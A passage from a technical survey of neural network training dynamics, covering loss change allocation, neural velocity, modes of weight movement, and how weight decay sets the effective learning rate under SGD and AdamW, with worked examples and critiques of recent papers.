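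Lan and colleagues used a similar correction, computing an extra gradient at the midpoint and using smaller intervals where necessary. For a ResNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected formula overestimated the total fall in the loss by about 1,190 per cent, while the corrected one was within 0.04 per cent.

They applied the method to small image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD and Adam. On average, 50 to 58 per cent of the weights with a non-zero allocation helped at each step. In the ResNet, the figure was 50.66 per cent, and a typical weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps. Most of the movement therefore cancels, either between weights or over time. However, these percentages count every weight equally, even though a few had unusually large allocations.

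When the allocations were added up within each layer, they showed that movement in the ResNet's first and last layers consistently raised the loss over ten runs, while movement in all the other layers lowered it. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values improved both the training and the test loss. Freezing the first layer brought no such benefit, because the other layers then helped less. A layer's allocation therefore measures how its movement changed the loss on one particular training path, and does not predict what would happen if the layer were frozen.

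Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates lagged too far behind its gradients. Momentum of 0.9 uses gradient information that is on average nine steps old, so they lowered the momentum in that layer alone. The layer went from raising the loss to lowering it, and the neighbouring layers eventually started to raise it, so the optimiser setting had changed where learning appeared to happen.

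Loss Change Allocation is still the most direct way to connect weight movement with the training loss. But it needs gradients over the whole training set, so Lan and colleagues used small networks. They also trained without weight decay or a falling learning rate, so the near-even split between movements that lower the loss and movements that raise it may not hold for a modern language model.

### Movement of the weights and change in the function

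Weights can also move without changing what the network computes. If a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, the weights $(1, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ give the same output. Moving from the first pair to the second is a displacement of 2.24, or 54 per cent of the original weight norm. Researchers have to run the network on some inputs to learn whether the function has changed.

Dalmasso, Bragagnolo and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Velocity for hyperparameter tuning*, did this for every neuron. They passed the same 100 images of random noise through the network after each epoch, a full pass over the training data. For neuron $i$, they scaled its list of outputs to a standard length and took the dot product $\rho_i^t$ with the list from the epoch before. The neural velocity is

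$$v_i^t = \bigl|(1-\rho_i^t) - \mu\, v_i^{t-1}\bigr|, \qquad \mu = 0.5$$

and the average over all neurons is the model's velocity. When this average levelled off for several epochs, the training program lowered the learning rate. When it fell below a threshold, training stopped.

They tested the method on image classifiers, including a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They report that it performed about as well as the best existing training recipes, without holding back any images for validation. That is useful when data are scarce. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, setting aside only 10 per cent of the training images reduced accuracy.

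Dalmasso and colleagues point out that neural velocity can be close to zero while the weights are still moving. Unlike the update norm, it can also show which neurons are changing. But a neuron could become better at recognising dogs or faces with little change in its response to noise images, which contain neither. Scaling the outputs to a standard length also hides any change that multiplies all of a neuron's outputs by the same number. A lower learning rate reduces neural velocity as well, so a low value may only mean that the schedule has slowed training.

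Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, looked for signs in the weights that a model had trained on data too close to its tests. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights four times, each on about 1.2 trillion tokens. The first run used varied data. The second used the same data but kept the learning rate high. The first half of the third run repeated a tenth of the data ten times. The first half of the fourth used data that another model had rewritten into more common words and standard forms. Both runs then switched to the varied data.

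Change variance measures how unevenly the weight changes are spread. Its profile across the layers was nearly identical in the three runs that shared a learning-rate schedule, even though they used different data. Keeping the learning rate high increased change variance by a factor of 1.3. This is strong evidence that the pattern of movement can follow the schedule and carry almost no information about the training data.

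Changes in effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses, differed with the data. Other evidence that the data had a lasting effect is weaker. Zou and colleagues treat a matrix as well-conditioned if an exponent fitted to its spectrum lies between 2 and 6. At the end, 78.6 per cent of matrices met this condition in the varied-data run and 77.2 per cent in the run with rewritten text. If the count covers the usual seven matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, the difference is three matrices out of 224. When the learning rate was kept high, 61.2 per cent of matrices met the condition.

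Zou and colleagues describe "spectral inertness", in which the weights change in size but the effective rank of the matrices hardly changes. Their example is AndesVL-4B, a public model for text and images. The weights differ between its standard and reasoning versions, but the effective rank is almost the same in every layer. Zou and colleagues describe this as little change in the model's representations, but they measured weight matrices, not the activations that the model produces on real inputs. The runs with controlled data did not show inertness, and in the run with rewritten text, the rank changed more than in the baseline.

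They also compared three public models with Qwen3-4B-Base, from which all three supposedly derive. In one set of attention weights, AndesVL and InternVL3.5 differed from the base by about 20 per cent of its norm. Qwen3-VL differed by 140 to 150 per cent in layers 2 to 20, where its correlation with the base was close to zero. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times that norm, or 141 per cent, so these layers are about as far from the base as random ones would be. They may have been retrained very heavily, or they may have started from other weights.

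The distance also doesn't track ability. Those attention weights moved as little in InternVL3.5 as in AndesVL, but InternVL3.5 scored 54.4 on MathVision, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, and AndesVL scored 27.1. Qwen3-VL, whose weights moved further, scored 51.6.

### How predictable the updates are

Some methods try to save computation by extrapolating the weights from their recent movement, and researchers have tried to forecast grokking from parameter velocity. Both depend on whether recent movement helps predict the next steps. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) tested this on 30 combinations of image classifier and optimiser, with the weights saved after each epoch. It also used public checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, from three models in Pythia, a family of open language models.

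Their simplest measure is sign agreement, the share of weights whose latest change has the same sign as their net change over the next five intervals. Random movement gives 0.5. In a further set of image-classifier runs, with various datasets and learning rates, sign agreement had a correlation of 0.978 with directedness, which is the displacement over those five intervals divided by the path length. Some correlation is expected, because both come from the same saved weights and measure how much successive movements cancel.

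Biases and normalisation parameters had higher sign agreement than the large weight matrices in 29 of 32 comparisons, and in all 32 with a more elaborate predictor. These small parameters may learn in a simpler way, but the difference could also arise because Pythia's training applies weight decay to the matrices and not to them.

Movement inside the matrices was mostly unpredictable, except in small "pockets" that made up about 6 per cent of the groups of weights examined. Most pockets disappeared within a checkpoint or two. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the weights kept moving, but partly back and forth. Sign agreement in all the large matrices soon fell below 0.5, so a weight that had just risen was more likely to fall than to rise again over the next 5,000 steps.

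One apparent event in that model was an artifact of the measurement. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000, the number of pockets in the attention matrices dropped from 51 to 3. The count is based on the fraction of future movement that lies outside the directions of recent movement, and the median of that fraction barely changed, from 0.9959 to 0.9952. Wang and colleagues counted a group as a pocket if it was more predictable than a baseline of randomly reshuffled groups, and the count dropped because the reshuffled groups had suddenly become more predictable. About 1 per cent of the weights, those with large movements, had begun to move together across the attention heads and dominated the reshuffled groups.

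The joint movement of that 1 per cent may well be interesting, but it is not the collapse one might infer from the count. Wang and colleagues rightly warn against treating such coincidences in time as evidence of a mechanism. Sign agreement also depends on the optimiser. At the same training loss, it was mostly lower with Adam than with SGD, and some optimisers with low agreement still produced accurate networks.

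### Modes of parameter motion

Individual weights are noisy, so several studies look for groups that move together. In *Enhancing Neural Training via a Correlated Dynamics Model*, Brokman, Betser and colleagues (2023) clustered weights by the correlation between their values over training. Ten or fewer groups, which they called modes, were usually enough to describe how the weights moved. Replacing each weight with a scaled and shifted copy of its group's representative weight gave networks that performed about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

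The weights of a single layer were usually spread over several modes, so modes do not correspond to individual layers. An outside cause can also make the histories of weights with unrelated functions correlate, as when a drop in the learning rate slows them all down.

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, also linked weight movement to changes in the network's output. He collected the differences between successive checkpoints and used a singular value decomposition to find a small set of directions that together reproduce all of them. Along each direction, called a mode, many weights move in fixed proportions. He then calculated how much the output changed with movement along each mode at each stage of training.

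For the 70-million-weight Pythia model, 51 checkpoints gave 50 modes. Honarvar used 128 pieces of text to rank them by their effect on the model's scores for possible next tokens, and tested them on 128 others. The top five accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in how those scores changed over training, while the five with the most parameter motion accounted for only 13 per cent. This is the clearest evidence so far that the largest weight movements in a network need not be the ones that change its behaviour.

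Twenty modes accounted for 96.7 per cent of the variance, yet the reconstructed model's top prediction never matched the real model's. A reconstruction can capture most of the variance and still get the top prediction wrong, because the variance covers all 50,304 token scores and the prediction depends only on the highest. Numerical error caused some of the mismatch, since even the full updates gave only 77.3 per cent agreement at the same precision. With 101 checkpoints and a more precise calculation, agreement was 96.9 per cent for the full updates and 64.1 per cent for 80 of the 100 modes.

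Honarvar also tested cause and effect. He trained a tiny transformer to copy whatever followed a token's previous appearance. He then retrained it from the same initial weights, removing the part of every gradient that pointed along the leading modes of the first run.

| Directions blocked during training | Accuracy on new examples at step 7,000 |
|---|---:|
| None | 95.7% |
| Top mode | 29.8% |
| Top three modes | 21.5% |
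| Top five modes | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar motion but less effect on the output | 86–89% |
| Top modes with their weights shuffled within each matrix | about 96% |

The controls make this convincing. Blocking the same amount of motion elsewhere did little harm, so it mattered which weights moved together. Oddly, blocking five modes did less damage than blocking three, and the paper covers only one small task. Honarvar also had to finish a full run before he could find the modes, so the method cannot yet give a warning during training. The modes identify movement that the network needed to learn to copy, but they extend over the whole network, and he did not trace them to the particular attention heads or circuits that do the copying.

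## The effective learning rate and how weight decay sets it

Suppose we multiply all the weights just before a normalisation layer by 10 midway through training. The layer cancels the factor, so the network still computes the same function. But the gradient norm for those weights drops to a tenth, and the next SGD step at the same nominal learning rate rotates the weight vector by only a hundredth of the angle it would have without the rescaling.

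The two weights $(3, 4)$ from the first example, with input $(-4, 3)$ and target $-2$, show why. If the network now divides its output by the weight norm, the weights become scale-invariant. The output is still 0 and the error is still 2, but the gradient is $(-1.6, 1.2)$, with norm 2. With $\eta = 0.01$, the update has length 0.02 and turns the weights by $0.02/5 = 0.004$ radians, or 0.23 degrees. If the weights start at $(30, 40)$ instead, the output and loss are the same, but the gradient norm is 0.2, so the update has length 0.002 and turns the weights by $0.002/50 = 0.00004$ radians.

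Only the direction of scale-invariant weights affects the function, so the angle measures how fast the relevant part of them changes. Neither the gradient norm nor the nominal learning rate measures this. The tenfold drop in the gradient norm looks like convergence, although the network still computes the same function, and the nominal learning rate stays at 0.01 while the weights turn a hundred times more slowly.

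### Why longer weights have smaller gradients

Scale invariance means that $L(cw) = L(w)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$, and then setting $c = 1$, gives

$$\langle w, \nabla L(w)\rangle = 0$$

The gradient is therefore at right angles to the weights. Differentiating with respect to $w$ instead gives $c\,\nabla L(cw) = \nabla L(w)$, so multiplying the weights by $c$ divides the gradient by $c$.

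Let $\tilde g$ be the gradient that weights with the same direction would have at length 1. The actual gradient norm is then $\|\tilde g\|/\|w\|$, and a small SGD step turns the weights by

$$\frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,\|\tilde g\|$$

The factor $\eta/\|w\|^2$ is the effective learning rate. In the example it is 0.0004, and multiplying it by $\|\tilde g\| = 10$ gives the angle of 0.004.

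This definition goes back to van Laarhoven's *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017). He concluded that weight decay helps networks with normalisation layers by keeping the effective learning rate up. Scale-invariant weights can shrink without changing the function, so the usual explanation, that small weights make the function simpler, doesn't apply to them.

### How the weight norm reaches equilibrium

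An update at right angles to the weights always lengthens them, by Pythagoras' theorem:

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

If $\|\tilde g\|$ stays constant, the fourth power of the weight norm grows by about $2\eta^2\|\tilde g\|^2$ per step. In the example it starts at 625 and grows by 0.02 per step, so it doubles in about 31,000 steps. By then the weight norm is 19 per cent larger and the effective learning rate is 29 per cent lower, although the scheduled learning rate hasn't changed. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) shows a similar decline in language models trained with Adam and no weight decay.

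Weight decay adds a shrinking factor:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)w_t - \eta g_t, \qquad \|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

At equilibrium the norm stays the same from step to step. Since $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ is almost exactly $1 - 2\eta\lambda$, this requires

$$2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2 = \eta^2\|g\|^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\eta\|g\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

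The last equation gives the angular update in terms of the optimiser's settings alone. The gradient affects the length at which the weights settle, $\|w\| = \sqrt[4]{\eta\|\tilde g\|^2/(2\lambda)}$, but not how fast they turn. A layer whose $\|\tilde g\|$ is 100 times larger than another's ends up with weights 10 times as long, but the weights of both layers turn at the same speed. The angular update equation also explains why Defazio found the same ratio of gradient norm to weight norm across the normalised layers of ResNet-50.

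With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the angular update at equilibrium is $\sqrt{0.00002}$, about 0.0045 radians or a quarter of a degree. Each gradient step moves the weight vector at right angles to itself by 0.45 per cent of its length. This lengthens the vector by 0.001 per cent, and weight decay shortens it by the same amount.

At each step, the fourth power of the weight norm moves a fraction $4\eta\lambda$ of the remaining distance to its equilibrium value. With these settings, it covers 63 per cent of the initial distance in 25,000 steps and 95 per cent in 75,000. The table gives the angular update in radians for two runs with the same settings and the same constant $\|\tilde g\|$, but different starting weight norms.

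| Steps | Weights start at half the equilibrium length | Weights start at twice the equilibrium length |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0179 | 0.0011 |
| 25,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0018 |
| 75,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0034 |
| 125,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0043 |

The two networks could compute the same function at step 0, yet the weights of one turn 16 times as fast as those of the other. The faster network then slows down fourfold and the slower one speeds up almost fourfold, and neither change depends on what the network has learned.

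### Equilibrium before convergence

Van Laarhoven predicted that the weight norm would settle at a value proportional to $\sqrt[4]{\eta/\lambda}$, and found roughly this in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. He gave the resulting effective learning rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but substituting his norm into $\eta/\|w\|^2$ gives $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. His experiments support the corrected version, because the best learning rate was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ constant.

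In *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks*, Chiley, Sharapov and colleagues (2019) derived $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ and called it the effective learning rate. They also criticised van Laarhoven for assuming that gradients do not pass back through the mean and variance in a normalisation layer. Developers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and leave $\lambda$ unchanged, so by their formula a batch four times as large only doubles the angular update.

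In *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the weight norm settles if $\|\tilde g\|$ stays steady for long enough, which can happen well before the end of training. Van Laarhoven had treated the steady norm as a result of convergence, but they pointed out that this cannot be right, because weights that keep turning by a fixed angle at every step have not converged.

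An angular update at its predicted level is not evidence of learning, because pure noise can produce the same equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, random gradients at right angles to the weights would also turn them by 0.0045 radians per step. After 100,000 steps, the cosine between the old and new weights would be about 0.37 on average, even though the network had learned nothing.

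Wan and colleagues checked the theory on ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with a constant learning rate of 0.2. In the layer they plotted, the weight norm and angular update agreed well with the predictions. They then used a common schedule that starts at 0.1 and divides the rate by 10 after 30, 60 and 80 epochs. Each cut immediately reduces the angular update tenfold, because the weight norm hasn't changed yet. The equilibrium value falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so the angular update then rises toward it as the weights shorten.

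The shortening takes at least $\ln(10)/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps at the new learning rate, or a tenth of that with momentum of 0.9. With momentum, this minimum is about 58,000 steps after the first cut, or roughly 12 epochs, and the measured angular update reached its new level within 15 epochs. After the second cut it is 576,000 steps, more than the whole 90-epoch run. Wan and colleagues confirmed the explanation by also dividing the weights by $\sqrt[4]{10}$ at each cut, which kept the angular update close to its predicted value throughout training.

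### AdamW and rotational equilibrium

AdamW's update hardly depends on the gradient norm, so if scale-invariant weights are 10 times longer, each update rotates them by a tenth of the angle, not a hundredth. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) calculated the value at which this angle settles for AdamW and several other optimisers. They describe a weight vector as being in rotational equilibrium when its average angular update is stable.

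They assume that noise dominates the gradient, so that the weights follow a random walk. With momentum, each gradient contributes to many later updates, and they add up all of its contributions. Adam scales each weight's gradient to a typical size of 1, so for a vector of $C$ weights the total contribution of one gradient has squared length $\eta^2C$. It is at right angles to the weights on average, and therefore at equilibrium

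$$2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2 = \eta^2C, \qquad \|w\| = \sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}}$$

A single update is shorter than the total contribution because averaging cancels some of the noise. Its typical length is $\eta\sqrt{C(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$, and dividing by the weight norm gives the angular update:

$$\sqrt{2\eta\lambda\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

For $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this angle is 0.0032 radians. The squared weight norm moves 63 per cent of the way to equilibrium in $1/(2\eta\lambda) = 5{,}000$ steps.

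For SGD with momentum, the angular update is $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda/(1+\beta)}$. In the earlier SGD example, momentum of 0.9 lowers it from 0.0045 to 0.0032 radians. Over many steps, however, random gradients turn the weights about three times as far as they would without momentum, because successive updates point in similar directions. Angular updates are therefore not directly comparable between runs with different momentum.

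Kosson and colleagues measured the angular update in ResNet-50 and in a GPT-2 modified to make each neuron's weights scale-invariant. At constant learning rates, the angular updates of the scale-invariant layers settled at the predicted values. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) proves a related result for other optimisers and then proposes fixing the weight norm directly.

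Two runs with the same product $\eta\lambda$ have the same equilibrium angle but can still train differently. Developers usually exempt biases from weight decay, so the size of the bias updates depends on $\eta$ and not on $\lambda$. The product also doesn't determine the norm of the weights at equilibrium, so the two runs can start at different distances from equilibrium. When Kosson and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with $\eta\lambda$ fixed at 0.0005, its accuracy still varied quite a bit with $\eta$.

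### Why Adam with L2 regularisation does not balance layers

Under Adam, L2 regularisation, the penalty on the squared weight norm, shrinks layers with large gradients less than others. Let $s$ be the typical size of an entry in $\tilde g$. The actual entries are then about $s/\|w\|$, and each step shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda\|w\|/s$ instead of $\eta\lambda$. Equilibrium now requires

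$$\frac{2\eta\lambda\|w\|^3}{s} = \eta^2C$$

The weight norm grows with the cube root of $s$, so the angular update shrinks by the same factor. A layer with a thousand times larger $s$ than another rotates a tenth as fast, whereas under AdamW both would rotate at the same speed.

Kosson and colleagues found that when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using Adam with L2 regularisation, angular updates varied about 30-fold between layers. Under AdamW the layers turned at similar speeds, and validation accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. Forcing the layers to turn equally fast under Adam with L2 regularisation roughly closed this gap. In a separate test, they made some neurons turn faster than others, and performance fell even after they retuned the settings. These results are good evidence that balanced turning speeds improve performance, at least in the networks they tried.

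*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) casts doubt on whether it matters in general. The paper reports training a small vision transformer on ImageNet with a version of AdamW that prevented the part of each update perpendicular to the weights from increasing their norm. This made almost no difference to the results.

A simple explanation is momentum. Adam's running average still includes gradients along which the weights have already moved, so the update points slightly outwards. In a random walk with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, this outward part causes about 95 per cent of the growth in the weight norm, and the part at right angles to the weights causes only 5 per cent. Removing that 5 per cent should barely affect the weight norm or the balance between layers, so the experiment is weak evidence against Kosson and colleagues' account.

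*Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) found that 88 to 94 per cent of the early growth in weight size in a 70-million-weight Pythia model came from alignment between the updates and the weights. The paper describes this alignment as the learning signal, but the same calculation shows that momentum alone could produce a share that high from random gradients.

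### Several meanings of "effective learning rate"

Van Laarhoven gave two definitions of the effective learning rate, $\eta/\|w\|^2$ for SGD and $\eta/\|w\|$ for Adam, as *MuonGS* (2026) notes in a short history of the term. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, use $\eta/\|w\|$ for each weight matrix. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) also defines the effective learning rate separately for each block of weights, but plots a single value based on the norm of all the parameters together, which depends most on the blocks with the largest norms.

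Wan and colleagues preferred the angular update because $\eta/\|w\|^2$ leaves out the size of $\tilde g$ and so does not measure how far the weights turn. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, calls the relative update $\|\Delta W\|/\|W\|$ an "angular learning rate" and also uses "effective step size" for the step size that Adam gives each weight. With momentum, "effective learning rate" can also mean $\eta/(1-\beta)$, which Defazio used to convert the learning rate to its plain SGD equivalent.

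The tenfold rescaling shows how much these quantities differ.

| Quantity | What it describes | Effect of making scale-invariant weights 10 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ | Step size for the direction of the weights under SGD | 100 times smaller |
| $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ | Step size for the direction under Adam | 10 times smaller |
| Angular update | The actual turn in one step | 100 times smaller under SGD, 10 times under Adam |
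| $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ | The turn per step at equilibrium under SGD without momentum | None |
| $\eta/(1-\beta)$ | Total step size from one gradient under SGD with momentum | None |
| $\eta/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$ | Adam's step size for one weight | Up to 10 times larger, once $\hat v$ has adjusted |

Adam's step size for each weight rises because the gradients have shrunk, even though the weights now rotate more slowly. A plot labelled "effective learning rate" could therefore rise, fall or stay flat after the same change.

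### Where transformers depart from the theory

The derivation requires weights to be exactly scale-invariant, and most weights in a transformer are not. Liu and colleagues give the residual connection as an example. Each block computes its output from a normalised copy of its input, then adds that output to the original input. Scaling the input therefore changes the input term of the sum but not the block's output. Embeddings, output layers and the learned multipliers in normalisation layers are also not scale-invariant.

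Attention has a different symmetry. It compares tokens by multiplying "queries" and "keys", each computed with its own weight matrix. Without normalisation in between, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the result unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) explains why the original and rescaled networks still diverge when trained with AdamW. For them to stay equivalent, the doubled matrix would have to move twice as far as the original and the halved one half as far, but Adam moves both by the same amount as the originals.

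When weights are not scale-invariant, their gradient updates can have a lasting component along the weights themselves. Kosson and colleagues show that under SGD with momentum, this component acts like extra weight decay if it points inwards and like weaker decay if it points outwards. They found that the layers of an unmodified GPT-2 often still turned at close to the predicted speed, so the theory is a useful approximation for transformers even though its main assumption fails.

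The analysis also assumes a steady state, which training does not always reach or maintain. In Kosson and colleagues' ResNet runs with a gradually falling learning rate, the weights fell out of equilibrium late in training because they could not shrink fast enough. In a small translation model, weight decay was too weak to have much effect before training ended. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) adds that, with momentum, this kind of theoretical model holds only if gradients are uncorrelated over time. Gradients that keep pointing the same way add up, so the weights grow faster than in a random walk.

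Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, tested what happens when updates point outwards. They used a language model with 17.65 million weights that normalises its queries, which makes the query matrices scale-invariant. If the cosine $c$ between the update and the weights is large enough, weight decay mainly cancels the outward push, and the equilibrium angle becomes $\eta\lambda/c$ instead of $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. In normal training $c$ averaged 0.033, while momentum alone would give about 0.045 at the peak learning rate. Changing how the program calculated gradients raised $c$ to 0.2, and the query matrices ended up 4.3 times as long and turned about half as fast.

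That change also altered the gradient in other ways and raised the test loss by 0.06. To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a version that kept only the outward push. The query matrices again turned about half as fast, at 0.52 times the normal angular update, but this did no measurable harm. The test loss rose by only 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero in three paired runs. Another version removed the outward push and kept the other changes. The matrices then turned 25 per cent faster than normal, and the loss was 0.074 higher. Gradient clipping acted on about a third of the steps in that version, which may account for some of the increase.

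## Testing the effective learning rate on real training runs

The gradient norm often starts to climb near the end of a long language-model run. Training may be becoming unstable, or the network may be learning something new. Another possible explanation is that the falling learning rate causes the climb through the equilibrium between weight decay and gradient updates. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the weight decay.

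### The late rise in the gradient norm

Defazio trained a language model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, using AdamW and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate from its peak along half a cosine wave. The gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training.

He traced the rise to the weights before normalisation layers. Under plain SGD, these weights turn by $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ per step at equilibrium. Dividing by $\eta$ gives the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm:

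$$\frac{\|g\|}{\|w\|} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}}$$

A tenfold fall in the learning rate therefore raises the target for this ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The gradient norm rises by a factor of only 1.8, because the weight norm also shrinks by a factor of 1.8. The effect is stronger with AdamW, whose equilibrium weight norm is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, so the same cut shrinks the weight norm by a factor of 3.2 and raises the gradient norm by the same factor. Defazio's formula for AdamW keeps the square root by weighting both norms with Adam's step sizes and ignoring momentum.

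He also trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using SGD with momentum and a cosine schedule. The ratios in the normalised layers quickly approached the predicted value, followed it for most of the run and then rose steeply. At the end they lagged behind the predicted value, which grows without limit as the learning rate approaches zero. The low learning rate also slows the shrinking of the weights.

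Defazio notes that a run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show the rise in the language model. The AdamW equilibrium calculation makes it possible to estimate how large the rise should be. With a changing learning rate, the squared weight norm follows

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 \approx (1-2\eta_t\lambda)\|w_t\|^2 + \eta_t^2 C$$

where $C$ is the number of weights. The table follows this equation through a cosine schedule, starting from equilibrium at the peak rate. It assumes that $\|\tilde g\|$, the gradient norm the weights would have at length 1, stays constant. Defazio does not give the best learning rate from his search, so his rows use 0.001, the lowest he tried. The last row uses the settings of K2-V2, the 70-billion-weight model.

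| Run | Steps | Final weight norm (start = 1) | Final gradient norm (start = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defazio's model, 200 billion tokens | 780,000 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| The same model, 10 billion tokens | 39,000 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| K2-V2, 12 trillion tokens | 1,250,000 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

The estimates for Defazio's model match his observations, in which the gradient norm more than doubled during the long training run and hardly rose during the short one. A higher learning rate would increase both figures.

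### Correcting the weight decay

If the falling learning rate causes the rise, weakening the weight decay at the same time should prevent it. Defazio replaced $\lambda$ in the normalised layers with

$$\hat\lambda_t = \lambda\,\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_{\max}}$$

The target ratio then stays at $\sqrt{2\lambda/\eta_{\max}}$ throughout the schedule. When the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights falls to a hundredth of its peak value instead of a tenth. Removing the learning rate from the weight decay term would make the problem worse, because the target would become $\sqrt{2\lambda}/\eta$ and rise tenfold over the same drop in learning rate.

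Defazio called the corrected optimisers AdamC and SGDC. In the language model, AdamC removed most of the late rise in the gradient norm and kept the weight norm much steadier. It also gave a noticeably lower loss, with the learning rate tuned separately for each optimiser. In ResNet-50, SGDC removed the rapid rise at the end, but the gradient norm still drifted slowly upward over the whole run, which his theory does not explain.

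Changing the setting that the theory identified removed the rise in two very different networks, which confirms the theory's prediction. The change worked even in a transformer, where the linear layers do not come directly before normalisation layers as the derivation requires. Defazio treated every linear layer except the output layer as if it did.

The lower loss is harder to interpret because AdamC makes the effective schedule steeper as well as flattening the gradient norm, and the steeper schedule could be the cause. With ordinary weight decay, the angular update at equilibrium is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta_t}$, but with AdamC it is proportional to $\eta_t$, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate slows the turning of the weights tenfold instead of about threefold.

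*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) studied another cause of rising gradient norms. Schedule-Free Learning averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate after warmup, and it computes each gradient at a point close to this average. With a weight decay of 0.05, the gradient norm more than doubled even though the learning rate did not fall. The average of many points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so the averaged weights have a smaller norm than the weights that went into them, which makes the gradients larger.

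A weight decay of 0.002 kept the gradient norm flatter, because the weights grew enough to offset the effect. Defazio then went back to the larger weight decay and divided each step size by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This gave the same final loss as the small weight decay and stopped the weight norm from growing steadily.

He concludes that a rising gradient norm indicates a rising effective learning rate, because $\eta/\|w\|^2$ is proportional to $\eta\|g\|^2$ under SGD. The two are proportional only while $\|\tilde g\|$ stays constant. A smaller batch, for example, raises the gradient norm but not the effective learning rate.

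### The exception in K2-V2

K2-V2 seems to meet the conditions for a late rise in gradient norm. It has normalisation layers, its training used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05, and its learning rate fell a hundredfold. But its gradient norm drifted upwards until about halfway through training and then fell, though it stayed above its initial level. The weight norm peaked near step 200,000 and then declined, more slowly towards the end. *K2-V2* notes that the falling gradient norm is not standard behaviour and leaves the explanation to future work.

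With K2-V2's settings, weight decay shrank the weights too slowly to cause a surge in the gradient norm at the end of the run. At the peak learning rate, it shortened them by only 0.00075 per cent per step, and later by much less. In the estimate above, the weights shrink by about 5 per cent over the last fifth of the run, so the gradient norm should rise by only about 5 per cent.

The settings do not explain why the gradients shrank. The weights of the network as a whole were also shrinking, which should have made the gradients larger. The gradients from different examples may have become less varied, or the fall may have come from the embeddings and the output layer, which do not follow the equilibrium equation. The published curves show only whole-network norms, so separate curves for each layer would help to distinguish these possibilities.

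The K2-V2 team also used the weight norm to choose the final learning rate. When the learning rate dropped below 1 per cent of its peak, the loss and the weight norm became "stale". The team suspected that learning had stalled, possibly because the updates were too small for the numerical precision, and kept the rate from falling below 1 per cent of its peak.

A flat weight norm is weak evidence that a model has stopped learning. If the learning rate schedule had continued to zero, weight decay could have shortened the weights by only 0.003 per cent over the last 20,000 steps, compared with 0.15 per cent at the 1 per cent floor. The weight norm would therefore look flat under the schedule that continued to zero, compared with the one that stopped at the floor, even if the model was still learning.

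### Learning rates across model widths

Trying many learning rates on a large model takes a lot of compute, so developers prefer to find the best one on a small model and transfer it. Under muP, they divide Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers by $m$ when they make the network $m$ times wider. Several groups had found that this transfers well only if they also multiply the weight decay $\lambda$ by $m$, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ the same. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) uses relative updates to explain why.

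They wanted an update to change a layer's outputs by the same proportion at every width. For a layer that multiplies its inputs $X$ by weights $W$ to give outputs $Y$, the change caused by an update $\Delta W$ is

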